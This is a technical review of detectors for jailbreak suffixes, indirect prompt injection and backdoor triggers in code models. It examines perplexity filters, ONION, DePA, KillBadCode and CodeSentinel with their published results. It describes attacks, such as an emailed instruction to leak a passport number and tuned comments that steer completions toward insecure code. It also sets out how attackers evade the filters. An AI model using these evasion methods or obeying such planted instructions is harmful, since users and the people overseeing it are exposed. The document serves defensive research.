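Perplexity filters first succeeded on chatbot prompts. In 2023, Jain and colleagues tested both generic filters, whole-prompt and windowed, on 20-token suffixes that Greedy Coordinate Gradient had tuned on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B. Each of five open models computed the perplexity of the prompts sent to it. The windowed filter caught every suffix on all five models. The whole-prompt filter missed 1 percent on ChatGLM-6B and none on the others.

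The filters also flagged ordinary instructions. The table shows how often, alongside the attack's success rate with no filter.

| Model | Attack success without a filter (%) | Ordinary instructions flagged, whole prompt (%) | Ordinary instructions flagged, windowed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco-7B | 96 | 5.7 | 16.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | 79 | 11.1 | 14.8 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 70 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| MPT-7B-Chat | 12 | 7.6 | 7.1 |
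| ChatGLM-6B | 4 | 4.4 | 2.5 |

The windowed filter raised the most false alarms on Guanaco and Vicuna, the two models that the attack fooled most often.

The suffixes were easy to find partly because the prompts were short. Suppose a 15-token request has a mean NLL of 3.0 and a 20-token suffix has a mean of 9.0 (both invented). Adding the suffix raises the mean to 6.43 and the perplexity from 20 to about 620. In a 1,000-token file with a mean NLL of 1.0, the same suffix would raise the mean only to 1.16.

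A newer scoring model produced similar results. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) used Qwen2.5-7B to score jailbreaks aimed at LLaMA-3.1-8B and removed those with the highest perplexity. Increasing the share removed from 10 to 20 percent eliminated 211 of the 424 remaining Greedy Coordinate Gradient prompts, but at most two from each of the three methods that write fluent text. About 40 percent of the fluent prompts that remained were successful jailbreaks.

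### Planted instructions in emails

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports tests that are closer to the problem in code, because the attacker isn't the user. A Gemini-based assistant retrieved text, such as an email, in which an attacker had planted an instruction to leak the user's passport number. The filter scored only the retrieved text, and the researchers set the threshold so that it flagged 1 percent of harmless emails. The windowed version worked best with windows of 20 tokens, detecting 81.0 percent of unreadable injections with no false positives and 90.5 percent with 1 percent false positives.

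The first tests used early versions of Gemini 1.5 and injections from three automated attacks. Beam Search produces unreadable tokens, while Actor Critic and TAP write ordinary sentences. The filter detected 75 percent of the Beam Search injections on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 68.75 percent on Gemini 1.5 Pro. On Pro, it detected none of the readable injections. The percentages for unreadable text may be based on very few strings, since 17 and 19 out of 21 would give 81.0 and 90.5 percent.

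The researchers then measured how often the attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.0 with the filter running, using injections they had generated without it.

| Attack | Injected text | Success without a defence (%) | Success with the filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | Unreadable | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| Actor Critic | Readable | 96.8 | 65.4 |
| TAP | Readable | 100 | 99.8 |

The filter made almost no difference to Beam Search's success rate here, although it had caught most Beam Search strings on Gemini 1.5. This is partly because a detection rate covers all the injections, while the success rates in the table cover only the best injection from each attack. If a filter catches three quarters of an attacker's strings, the attacker can use one of the rest. The drop in Actor Critic's success rate is harder to explain because its text is readable. Perhaps the filter flagged the strongest injection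 and left a weaker one.

When the researchers reran the attacks with the filter in place, the best success rates were between 62.4 and 75.0 percent. The rates for Beam Search and TAP were lower than before, but little of that drop can be credited to the filter, since an attacker could have kept using the earlier injections. Attackers who know of a filter can also lower their injections' perplexity scores, and *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) found that a very simple change to planted text defeated perplexity filtering.

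None of these detection rates can be applied to code. The threshold came from emails, and the researchers warned that one threshold or window size might not suit every topic. They also noted that a well-built filter may add no computation, because a model computes token probabilities anyway. That applies only when the operator of the protected model runs the filter. A defender with a surrogate model has to run it separately on every file.

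### Poisoned training code

The most detailed results for code come from training data. Rubel and colleagues tried three perplexity scores on their poisoned Python files. Each file contained a trigger, such as a licence notice in a comment, in which the attacker had replaced one or two tokens with random ones.

The first score was whole-file perplexity, covered in the previous section. Discarding the 2 percent of files with the highest perplexity removed at most 3.18 percent of the poisoned files, slightly more than the 2 percent that random selection would have removed.

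For the second score, the researchers used a model already trained on the poisoned data and treated *low* perplexity as suspicious, because they expected the model to have memorised the parts of the trigger shared by every poisoned file. This score worked much better than the first. For nine of the ten attack variants, removing 80 percent of the poisoned files meant discarding only about 3 to 6 percent of the data. For the tenth, it meant discarding 52 percent.

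Rubel and colleagues concluded that this score, like spectral signatures, was mainly finding near-duplicates. When they repeated the test for one attack on data with almost no duplicates, discarding 2 percent of the data removed only 1 percent of the poisoned files, which is worse than chance. Removing 80 percent of the poisoned files meant discarding about 72 percent of the data. The method would also be of little use at inference time, because a deployed model has normally not trained on the file it is reading and so has no memorised trigger to recognise.

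The third score used the same poisoned model but compared each token with the one before it:

S = max PPLᵢ / PPLᵢ₋₁, with the maximum taken over all positions i in the file.

The perplexity of a single token with probability p is 1/p, so the ratio equals pᵢ₋₁/pᵢ. It is large when the model assigns a high probability to one token and a very low probability to the next. A random token in the middle of a memorised trigger should cause such a jump. But removing 80 percent of the poisoned files would have required discarding more than half of the data. For nine of the ten variants, only 2.3 to 2.7 percent of the files flagged at that level were poisoned. Poisoned files made up about 2.5 percent of the data set, so picking files at random would have done about as well.

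Harmless code probably contains many jumps of the same size. If a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to an opening bracket and 0.001 to the unfamiliar name after it, the ratio is 990. A file of a thousand tokens may have dozens of such jumps. Since the score keeps only the largest ratio in the file, the attacker's random token raises the score only if it produces a larger ratio than all of them.

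### Injected comments at inference time

Only one published experiment appears to have tested whether a generic filter can stop a payload in the code a model is reading, which is the question that matters for a deployed model. The developers of a 2025 attack on code completion ran the experiment, and Cheng and colleagues later used that attack as one of six to test CodeSentinel.

In this attack, a malicious editor extension adds a comment, usually 5 to 10 tokens long, above the line that the model is about to complete. An algorithm has tuned the comment to make the model write insecure code. With GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, the attack raised the share of insecure completions from 22 to 73 percent. Most of the comments mix words, code and stray symbols in a way that people can't easily interpret, so they should be among the easiest payloads in code for a perplexity filter to find.

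The developers followed the filter design of Jain and colleagues and tried two thresholds:

- **Best F1 score.** They chose the threshold that best detected attacked prompts in a set of security-related tasks. On tasks held back for testing, the filter caught over 89 percent of the attacked prompts. They then applied it to harmless completion tasks based on HumanEval, a collection of short programming problems. The number of correct completions fell to less than 30 percent of what it had been without the filter.
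- **No harmless prompt blocked.** They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any harmless prompt. The filter then caught none of the attacks.

The second threshold follows the rule that Jain and colleagues used in 2023, when the filter caught nearly every attack. Their acceptable prompts were short requests in plain English, which were probably all fairly predictable. The harmless code varied so much more that at least one harmless prompt had a perplexity as high as that of any attacked prompt.

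The fall in correct completions suggests that the filter blocked roughly 70 percent of the harmless tasks. Blocking prompts at random at that rate would have caught about 70 percent of the attacks, so the filter's recall of 89 percent is less impressive than it looks. The threshold with the best F1 score may still produce many false alarms, because a filter that flags everything has an F1 score of 0.67 if half the prompts in a test contain an attack.

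The comparison isn't entirely fair to the filter, because the harmless tasks came from a different source than the attacked ones, and a threshold fitted to one kind of code may work poorly on another. But a completion service also receives code unlike anything in its calibration sample. The test was also small, with only 64 tasks, four for each of 16 types of vulnerability.

The developers reported results for only these two thresholds, and an operator might prefer one in between that blocks, say, 1 percent of harmless prompts. They also didn't separate the results for whole-prompt and windowed filters. In theory, a short window should detect a comment of 5 to 10 tokens much better than an average over the whole prompt, but nobody appears to have published a test of this on injected code. The experiment did not include readable instructions like those in the grading attacks, which should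 be harder for the filter to detect than tuned fragments.

Other related studies leave the same gap. Yang and colleagues used fragments of about the same length. They considered human inspection the only feasible way to detect the fragments, so they measured stealth by counting tokens and characters. Cheng and colleagues compared CodeSentinel only with detectors built for code, none of which is a generic whole-file filter. *QueryIPI* (2025) compares the average and windowed perplexity of malicious and ordinary tool descriptions for coding agents, but these descriptions are instructions for using a tool, not source code.

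### A filter in a real product

Generic perplexity filters are also available in products. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's library for adding safety checks to applications built on language models, includes two perplexity checks. *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* presents them as a fast and cheap alternative to asking a language model whether an input is safe. They score inputs with gpt2-large, a larger version of the GPT-2 model that Alon and Kamfonas used.

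NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* explains that jailbreak attempts typically have higher perplexity than other inputs. Yet one of the two checks flags low-perplexity inputs if they are long enough. According to the library's code reference, *nemoguardrails.library.jailbreak_detection.heuristics.checks*, the check divides an input's length by its perplexity and flags the input if the result is above a threshold. The default threshold is 89.79. This check could catch long handwritten jailbreaks that a plain perplexity filter misses.

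Source code is often long and predictable too. Suppose gpt2-large gives a harmless program a perplexity of 10, and the check counts length in characters. The check would then flag the program if it were longer than about 900 characters, or perhaps 25 lines. At a perplexity of 50, the limit would be about 4,500 characters. Most ordinary source files would probably exceed these limits. A gibberish payload could help a file pass, because it would raise the perplexity and so lower the score.

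The second check flags an input if the perplexity of its beginning or end is too high, which suits it to the suffixes that Greedy Coordinate Gradient produces. NVIDIA sets the default threshold at 1,845.65, equivalent to a mean NLL of about 7.5 per token. Random tokens from a large vocabulary would exceed that, but the planted comment in the earlier worked example, with a mean NLL of 4.0, would be far below it. A payload in the middle of a file could also fall outside the text this check scores.

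According to NVIDIA's documentation, the checks run on the user's message to the model. An indirect payload usually arrives in a retrieved file, so the standard setup might never score it. To use the checks on code, a developer would have to pass each retrieved file to them separately and set new thresholds using a sample of harmless code.

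## Does scoring lines or tokens instead of whole files help?

A defender can delete one piece of a file and measure how the perplexity changes, instead of scoring the whole file. If the perplexity falls, the piece was probably less predictable than the text around it. Three detectors built to counter poisoned training data work this way. ONION deletes words, DePA deletes lines, and KillBadCode deletes tokens and adds up the effects over a whole data set.

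### Deleting words from prose

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, set out to protect text classifiers that an attacker had trained to respond to a trigger, often a rare word such as "cf" dropped into a sentence. ONION gives the i-th word the score

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ,

where p₀ is the sentence's perplexity under GPT-2 and pᵢ is its perplexity without that word. ONION removes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the rest of the sentence to the classifier.

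Averaged over five attacks and three data sets, ONION lowered the attack success rate by 56 percentage points and accuracy on normal text by only one point. In one test on film reviews, only 56 percent of the words it removed from poisoned sentences were triggers. Removing the other words did little damage because a classifier can usually judge a review with a word missing.

One of the five attacks used a complete sentence as its trigger, and its success rate fell by an average of 38 points, compared with 62 for the attacks that used single words. Deleting one word from a fluent sentence leaves the others in place, and the neighbouring words probably made each word fairly predictable. An instruction planted in a comment would have the same advantage.

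### Why single tokens work badly in code

To use ONION on code, *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) replaced GPT-2 with CodeGPT, which has the same architecture but was trained on source code. But even with a better scoring model, deleting a token often makes the code invalid. In the line `return total / count`, deleting `total`, `/` or `count` leaves invalid Python, to which a code model will usually assign a lower probability than the original. Only deleting `return` leaves valid code. Most tokens in a program, including those in a payload, therefore tend to get negative scores.

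In a C example from *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, every token of a planted dead statement scored below zero. Some harmless tokens scored above zero, including `static`, a modifier that can be removed without making the code invalid.

The same researchers tested ONION on 20 combinations of attack and task, with CodeLlama-7B as the scoring model and a threshold of zero. In all 20, it flagged a larger share of the clean samples than of the poisoned ones, with averages of 71 and 32 percent. Inserting a trigger shouldn't make a program look cleaner, so perhaps the researchers counted a poisoned sample as detected only if ONION picked out the trigger itself.

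### Deleting lines instead

Tsai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity*, chose the line as the unit because a line of code usually contains one complete operation. Their detector, DePA, looks for dead code in training data. For a program of n lines, it gives line i the score

PPL-Line(i) = [Σ PPL(text + code(j)) − PPL(text + code(i))] / (n − 1), with the sum running over all n lines j.

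Here code(j) is the program without line j, and "text" is the task description that comes with each program in the data set. DePA flags a line if its score is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for that program.

The following function has one dead line, which sets a variable that nothing uses. The perplexities are invented.

| Line | Perplexity without this line | DePA score |
|---|---|---|
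| `def average(readings):` | 5.0 | 4.125 |
| `total = sum(readings)` | 4.6 | 4.225 |
| `colour = "teal".upper()` | 3.0 | 4.625 |
| `count = len(readings)` | 4.5 | 4.250 |
| `return total / count` | 4.4 | 4.275 |

The five perplexities add up to 21.5, so the dead line's score is (21.5 − 3.0)/4 = 4.625. The scores have a mean of 4.3 and a standard deviation of 0.170, which puts the threshold at 4.555. Only the dead line's score exceeds it.

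The "PPL-Line" score is always highest for the line whose deletion lowers the perplexity most, because the sum in the score is the same for every line. Despite its name, it does not measure the perplexity of the line itself. DePA is in effect ONION applied to lines instead of words, with a threshold that adapts to each program.

Deleting whole lines helps because the remaining Python code is usually valid, although deleting the opening line of an `if` block makes its indented body invalid. The adaptive threshold helps with long files, where deleting any single line barely changes the perplexity, because DePA compares these small changes only with one another.

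DePA's threshold works poorly for both very short and long programs. In a program of n lines, no score can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations above the mean, so DePA can't flag anything in a program of three lines or fewer. In a long program, it will nearly always flag at least one line, even if every line is harmless, because some line has to be the least predictable. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 6.7 percent of lines would exceed the threshold, or about 67 in a harmless 1,000-line file.

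Long lines also tend to get more extreme scores. If we ignore the effect on later lines, deleting a line of m tokens with mean NLL b from a file of n tokens with mean NLL a lowers the file's mean by m(b − a)/(n − m). In a 200-token file with a mean of 1.0, deleting a six-token payload with a mean of 4.0 lowers the file's mean by 0.09. Deleting a harmless 20-token line with a mean of 2.5 lowers it by 0.17, so DePA would rank the harmless line as more suspicious.

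### What DePA's scores mean

Tsai and colleagues tested DePA on four collections of short Python programs: MBPP, HumanEval, MathQA-Python and APPS. They poisoned 5 percent of the programs with four kinds of dead code, two fixed and two generated from templates. Each kind placed a statement that prints, logs or raises an error inside a condition that is never true or a loop that never runs. They used CodeLlama-7B-Instruct as DePA's scoring model, and ran ONION with two scoring models and two ways of splitting code into tokens.

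| Detector | F1 | AUROC | Accuracy in locating dead code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DePA | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| ONION, CodeLlama, model's tokens | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| ONION, CodeLlama, Python tokens | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| ONION, CodeGPT, model's tokens | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| ONION, CodeGPT, Python tokens | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

These F1 scores need a baseline. A detector that flags every program has a recall of 1 and, at 5 percent poisoning, a precision of 0.05. Its F1 is

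2 × 0.05 × 1 / (0.05 + 1) = 0.095.

Flagging half of the programs at random gives an F1 of about 0.091, so a score of 0.09 is almost no evidence that ONION can detect dead code. With CodeGPT, ONION scored 0.09 in every MBPP run, whether the researchers had inserted one piece of dead code or 20, which suggests that it was flagging nearly everything. Its AUROC with CodeGPT was also at chance.

DePA's AUROC of 0.80 is well above chance, but its F1 of 0.28 implies many false alarms. If DePA caught every poisoned program, its precision would be 16 percent and its false positive rate 27 percent. If it caught half of them, its precision would be 19 percent. At a false positive rate of 27 percent, in a repository where one file in 10,000 is poisoned, DePA would raise about 2,700 false alarms for each real one.

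The average F1 also covers only MBPP and HumanEval, which have the shortest programs, averaging eight or nine lines. HumanEval has 164 programs, so only about eight were poisoned in each run. Some MBPP runs used 3 to 20 insertions per program, and without those runs the average F1 is 0.26.

Tsai and colleagues got their best F1, 0.45, with a stricter threshold of 1.9 standard deviations. They chose that threshold by comparing results across thresholds, so a defender who fixed one in advance might do worse.

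DePA is better at showing where the dead code is. Its accuracy was 0.85 across all four collections, measured only on programs that contain dead code, so false alarms on clean programs don't lower it. DePA is therefore more useful for reviewing a suspicious file than for screening a whole repository. Accuracy fell as programs got longer, from an average of about 0.98 on HumanEval to about 0.75 on APPS, where programs average 27 lines.

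DePA's running time also increases with program length, because it scores one version of the program for every line. On two RTX 4090 graphics cards, it processed 149 MBPP programs a minute but only 5.5 APPS programs, or about 11 seconds each. If the time grows with the square of the length, a 270-line file would take about 18 minutes, which is too long for a developer waiting for a code suggestion.

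In another test on MBPP, Tsai and colleagues tuned the dead code to evade DePA. DePA's F1 fell to 0.19, and its accuracy in locating the dead code fell to 0.70. ONION scored 0.10 with CodeGPT and 0.05 with CodeLlama. DePA still beat the flag-everything baseline, but at full recall, an F1 of 0.19 corresponds to a precision of only about 10 percent.

The original dead code was probably easy to detect because a random number test around a warning message has little to do with a beginner's exercise in list handling, and the four kinds of dead code closely resembled one another. None of them was a fluent instruction to a model. DePA might give a planted comment a high score, but it could also score an ordinary comment highly, since English is usually harder to predict than code. Tsai and colleagues warn that DePA may also work poorly in languages such as C++, where one line can contain several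 statements, and on long statements that run over several lines.

### Adding up the evidence across a data set

KillBadCode returns to deleting tokens, but it doesn't judge each program separately. It trains a small model on about 2,000 clean samples of code, then deletes each token of every suspect sample in turn. Whenever a deletion lowers the cross-entropy H, it adds the decrease to a running total for that token:

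Δ(t) = Σ max(0, H(s) − H(s without this occurrence of t)), summed over every occurrence of token t in every sample s.

KillBadCode treats the ten tokens with the highest totals as suspected triggers and discards every sample that contains one of them. Suppose deleting a rare but harmless name lowers cross-entropy by 0.9 in the only sample where it appears, while deleting a trigger lowers it by 0.3 in each of 200 samples. ONION would rank the harmless name higher, but KillBadCode would rank the trigger higher because it adds up the reductions across samples, which gives 60 for the trigger and 0.9 for the name.

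In the developers' own tests, with 1 percent of the training samples poisoned, KillBadCode caught every poisoned sample in all 20 combinations of attack and task. Its false positive rate ranged from 0.5 to 23.4 percent. The paper gives an average of 8.3 percent, but the 20 results average 6.8 percent. With 1 percent of samples poisoned, a false positive rate of 6.8 percent would mean a precision of about 13 percent. But the paper reports precision between 78 and 100 percent, which would fit a test set that was about half poisoned.

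Low precision matters less when cleaning training data. For CodeBERT models trained to find defects in C code, cleaning the data with KillBadCode cut the average attack success rate from 99 to 34 percent and hardly changed accuracy. The rate for a model trained on clean data was 31 percent.

The small scoring model, a 4-gram model that predicts each token from the three before it, did better than much larger ones. In a test with one kind of trigger, it flagged 3.8 percent of clean samples, compared with 65 percent for CodeBERT and 93 percent for CodeLlama. The developers think the larger models use the wider context to interpret a trigger, so deleting it changes their predictions less. If so, a defender can't assume that a stronger scoring model will make a better detector.

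They also compared planted dead code with dead code that programmers had written themselves, using 20 samples of each. The planted code raised the 4-gram model's perplexity score by an average of 0.150, while the programmers' own dead code lowered it by 0.267. The sample is small, but it supports the idea that dead code stands out when it doesn't fit the surrounding program. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) reports an outside test of KillBadCode at 5 percent poisoning. KillBadCode caught virtually all dead-code triggers, with F1 scores of 0.35 to 0.45, but only 18 to 29 percent of triggers fitted to the surrounding code.

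*A Lightweight Defense against Code Poisoning Attacks Based on Code Naturalness* (Yuan, Sun et al., 2025) adds two filters to reduce false positives. One keeps a token under suspicion only if it appears mostly in samples with a particular label, and the other checks whether the token can be removed without breaking the code. For template-generated dead code in the C defect task, the false positive rate fell from 14.9 to 2.0 percent while recall stayed at 100 percent.

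The method relies on a clean reference sample. When Yuan and colleagues poisoned 0.5 percent of that sample, recall dropped from 100 percent to 0.11 percent, presumably because the model had learned to treat the trigger as normal. They suggest training separate models on different parts of the sample and comparing the tokens each one flags.

These methods are hard to apply to a single file at inference time. A file that a model is about to read has no poisoned label, so the label filter can't be used. An injected comment may also occur only once, which gives KillBadCode little evidence to add up. KillBadCode could still help a defender scan a whole repository for a reused payload. But Yuan and colleagues say the method isn't suitable for triggers in comments, where a readable instruction is most likely to be. They also expect it to do worse on attacks that insert no tokens, such as changes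 of coding style. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) similarly finds that defences designed for injected triggers, including KillBadCode, don't consistently help against backdoors that exist without anyone injecting a trigger.

Another reason to expect weaker results on injected payloads is that a poisoning trigger usually has to be unusual to work. In the KillBadCode experiments, an attack on code search largely failed when its trigger was the common token `get`, which appears in 61 percent of the Python samples, because `get` appeared in too many other contexts in the training data. A planted instruction can use common words and still work, since the model has already learned what they mean.

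## Can a detector measure what a piece of code does to the model?

A planted instruction in common words may receive a normal perplexity score, but it helps the attacker only if it changes the protected model's output. A detector can therefore delete a comment or rename a variable and measure how much the output changes. CodeSentinel (Cheng and colleagues, June 2026) combines this influence test with pattern matching and a score based on improbable tokens. It runs before the protected model and passes it a cleaned copy of the file.

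### How CodeSentinel examines a file

CodeSentinel parses the file and collects its comments, strings, identifiers and decoys. To find decoys, it scores each statement or block from 0 to 1 on reachability and salience. Reachability measures how well calls, control flow and data flow connect the code to the program's entry points. Salience estimates how strongly the code will attract the model's attention. CodeSentinel treats code with high salience and low reachability as a decoy.

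Three layers then check these nodes, starting with the cheapest. Once a layer flags a node, the later layers skip it.

Layer 1 looks for phrases that try to override instructions, suspicious command templates, invisible characters, dense punctuation and very long unbroken strings. It also multiplies salience by (1 − reachability). A block with a salience of 0.9 therefore scores 0.81 if its reachability is 0.1, but only 0.09 if its reachability is 0.9.

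Layer 2 takes the NLLs that a surrogate model assigns to each node's tokens and averages only the highest. Suppose a comment has eight tokens with NLLs of 1, 1, 2, 1, 9, 10, 1 and 1. Their mean is 3.25, while the mean of the top two is 9.5. The share of tokens averaged depends on the type of node and on how evenly the NLLs are spread. If the basic share were 30 percent (an invented figure), Layer 2 would average two tokens here, and three if all eight had the same NLL. Layer 2 also records the highest average NLL in any short window and the largest jump in NLL between neighbouring tokens.

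Layer 2 then compares each value with clean nodes of the same type:

Z = (value − mean for clean nodes of that type) / their standard deviation.

If clean comments average 6.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5 (also invented), the comment above gets a Z of 2.3. Clean strings might average 9.0 with a standard deviation of 2.0, because some of them contain hashes and keys. The same eight tokens in a string would get a Z of only 0.25. Calibrating by type should reduce false alarms on hashes, but it also makes an odd payload harder to catch in a string than in a comment.

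Layer 3 is for payloads that look natural. It neutralises one node at a time by deleting a comment, replacing a string with a safe one, renaming a variable wherever it appears, or replacing an unreachable block with a statement that does nothing. It then runs the surrogate model on the original and modified files and compares the predictions at a single position. In code completion, this is the token after the cursor. In security review, it is the first token of the answer, such as "vulnerable" or "safe".

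Each test needs another run of the surrogate, so Layer 3 tests only a limited number of nodes per file. It chooses nodes whose tokens have very different NLLs inside the file and on their own. Many harmless names meet this criterion, because a name that is improbable on its own becomes predictable once it has appeared in the file. The NLLs of an instruction unrelated to the code might differ much less, so Layer 3 might never test it, and then only Layer 1's patterns are likely to catch it.

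### Jensen-Shannon divergence

Layer 3 measures the change in predictions with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, or JSD. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same possible outputs y, with M = (P + Q)/2 as their average, the standard definition is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(y) log[P(y)/M(y)] + ½ Σ Q(y) log[Q(y)/M(y)].

With natural logarithms, the JSD is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2, about 0.693, for distributions with no output in common.

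Suppose the surrogate reviews a function that contains a suspicious comment and gives "safe" a probability of 0.8 and "vulnerable" 0.2. With the comment deleted, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. The average of the two distributions is 0.45 and 0.55. The KL divergence from this average is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.55) = 0.258 with the comment and 0.1 ln(0.1/0.45) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.55) = 0.293 without it. The JSD is the mean of these two values, 0.275. If deleting the comment had lowered the probability of "safe" only to 0.75, the JSD would have been about 0.002.

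The JSD doesn't show whether the change made the verdict more accurate. A truthful comment saying that the caller has already checked a pointer could change the verdict just as much as a false one.

In code completion, the JSD can be misleading in two ways. Suppose the surrogate gives the variable name `total` a probability of 0.7 as the next token. If Layer 3 renames `total` to `v1` throughout the file and the 0.7 moves to `v1`, the JSD is 0.7 × ln 2, or about 0.49, even though both completions mean the same thing. A detector could avoid this by treating the two names as one, but Cheng and colleagues don't describe such a step. The JSD at the cursor may also be close to zero even though a payload changes an argument near the end of the line, if the first token after the cursor stays the same.

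### Results on six attack families

Cheng and colleagues compared CodeSentinel with DePA, KillBadCode and CodeGarrison, the trained classifier from *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (2025). The table gives F1 scores by node. INSEC is the completion attack that defeated a generic perplexity filter in the earlier experiment.

| Attack | Kind of payload | CodeSentinel | CodeGarrison | DePA | KillBadCode |
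|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEC | Tuned fragment | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| ShadowCode | Tuned fragment | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| XOXO | Natural-looking change | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| ITGen | Natural-looking change | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Flashboom | Decoy aimed at code reviewers | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| CoTDeceptor | Obfuscation aimed at code reviewers | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
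| Average | | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

CodeSentinel did best on every attack except Flashboom, even though Cheng and colleagues designed Layer 1's reachability score specifically for Flashboom. Layer 3 was the strongest of the three layers on its own, and also the slowest.

Four of CodeSentinel's five authors also developed DePA, so the comparison is not independent. They presumably ran DePA competently, but nobody else appears to have tested CodeSentinel. KillBadCode was at a disadvantage because it relies on a trigger that recurs across a data set. The CodeSentinel paper also doesn't explain how it converted DePA's line scores into node scores.

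F1 is hard to interpret here because the paper doesn't give the share of nodes that contained payloads. A detector with 67 percent recall and no false alarms has an F1 of 0.80. If half of the nodes were payloads, a detector with 90 percent recall that flagged 35 percent of the harmless nodes would also have an F1 of 0.80. CodeSentinel's AUROC by node was 0.82, so in a file with 100 harmless nodes, about 18 would on average rank as more suspicious than a random payload.

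Likelihood-based methods scored lower on natural-looking payloads, as theory predicts, but the evidence is weak because there were only two attacks of each kind. DePA averaged 0.58 on the two attacks with tuned fragments and 0.45 on the two with natural-looking changes. Most of that gap comes from ITGen, since DePA scored slightly higher on the natural-looking XOXO (0.56) than on the tuned ShadowCode (0.54). KillBadCode averaged 0.32 on tuned fragments and 0.26 on natural-looking changes. CodeGarrison, which doesn't use likelihood, scored about the same on both kinds.

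Cheng and colleagues also measured how often attacks succeeded against three commercial models, with and without cleaning. CodeSentinel's scores came from a local surrogate.

| Protected model | Attack success before cleaning (%) | After cleaning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27.11 | 7.72 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | 18.32 | 5.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.14 | 8.28 |

Cleaning stopped about two thirds of the successful attacks on the GPT and Gemini models and slightly more on Claude. None of the three was among its developer's strongest models when the paper appeared. The paper also doesn't compare cleaning with the obvious alternative of deleting every comment and giving every variable a neutral name. That would need no detector and might stop as many attacks, though it would degrade harmless code more.

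### The cost to harmless code

By default, CodeSentinel edits only the copy the model reads, not the repository. It doesn't guarantee that the cleaned copy would behave like the original. A stricter mode makes only changes that follow the language's rules, such as renaming a variable throughout its scope, and rejects any edit that doesn't parse.

Harmless programs from HumanEval and MBPP compiled as often after cleaning as before, but the share of MBPP programs that passed their tests fell from 96.11 to 89.88 percent. For example, replacing a string that a program returns could make the program fail a test even though it still compiles.

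On RepoBench, a benchmark for completing code in larger repositories, exact match fell from 100 to 67.33 percent. A model's completions are unlikely to match the reference answers every time, so this measure probably compares the cleaned text with the original. If so, CodeSentinel altered about one harmless sample in three. BLEU-4, which measures overlap in sequences of up to four tokens, fell by only 5.95 points, so the edits were mostly small. A developer would still often get suggestions based on an altered file.

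### Unfamiliar attacks and informed attackers

The main results use thresholds that Cheng and colleagues chose with examples from all six attack families. To estimate performance on a new attack, they left out each family in turn when choosing the thresholds, then tested on it. F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.67 on XOXO and from 0.77 to 0.63 on ITGen. Both of these lower scores are slightly below CodeGarrison's in the main test. F1 rose from 0.79 to 0.87 on Flashboom and didn't change on the other three families.

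The average fell only to 0.76, but this is a mild test of unfamiliar attacks because the researchers had designed the layers with these attacks in mind, and leaving out a family changed only the thresholds. The drops on XOXO and ITGen suggest that choosing the right threshold for suspicious influence depends on having seen similar payloads.

Cheng and colleagues then tested three strategies for an attacker who knows how CodeSentinel works:

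| Strategy | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Add harmless but surprising nodes, so that Layer 3 spends its tests on them | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Repeat the payload in several places | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Adjust the surrounding code so that the payload is less surprising | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The paper labels these scores AUROC in its table but F1 in its text. AUROC seems more likely, because the starting value matches the AUROC of 0.82 reported elsewhere in the paper. If so, a score of 0.62 is not far above chance.

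Repetition works because Layer 3 neutralises one node at a time. If either of two copies is enough to steer the model, neutralising one changes nothing, so neither copy seems to matter. A defender could group identical nodes and neutralise them together, but this wouldn't catch copies with different wording. Testing every combination would take too much compute. A file with 50 candidate nodes has 20,875 sets of one, two or three nodes, and each would need another run of the surrogate.

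In a separate test, attacks tuned to evade DePA lowered its F1 from 0.50 to 0.23 and CodeSentinel's from 0.81 to 0.72. Because the attacks did not target CodeSentinel, the test is weak evidence of how CodeSentinel would perform against payloads tuned to evade it.

### Harmless comments and names also change the output

A more basic weakness of influence tests is that ordinary comments and names also affect the model's output, because programmers write them to explain what code does and the model uses that information.

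*Talking to Itself While Coding* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) measured the effect of ordinary comments on four models of up to about nine billion parameters. The researchers placed comments written by a stronger model at the start of each answer to a programming problem. Comments that described a correct solution raised the success rate by an average of 17.2 percentage points, while comments written for a different problem lowered it by 20.8 points. An influence test could flag both sets of comments, although neither was an attack.

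Vitale, Scalabrino and Guglielmi (2026), in *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing*, found that comments made two fine-tuned models up to three times as accurate at fixing bugs. The gain was largest when comments were present in both training and use. This result may overstate the effect of everyday comments, because a language model wrote the study's comments from the corrected code. Other results are mixed. *Inside Out* (2025) cites one study in which removing comments improved most models' performance, and another in which missing comments made little difference but incorrect ones lowered performance substantially.

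Names have a similar effect. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) replaced local names with placeholders such as `var0`, much as Layer 3 does, but all at once. They then asked GPT-4o-mini whether a description matched the code. Its accuracy fell from 88.3 percent with the original names to 79.7 percent with placeholders, and to 67.9 percent with names from an unrelated program.

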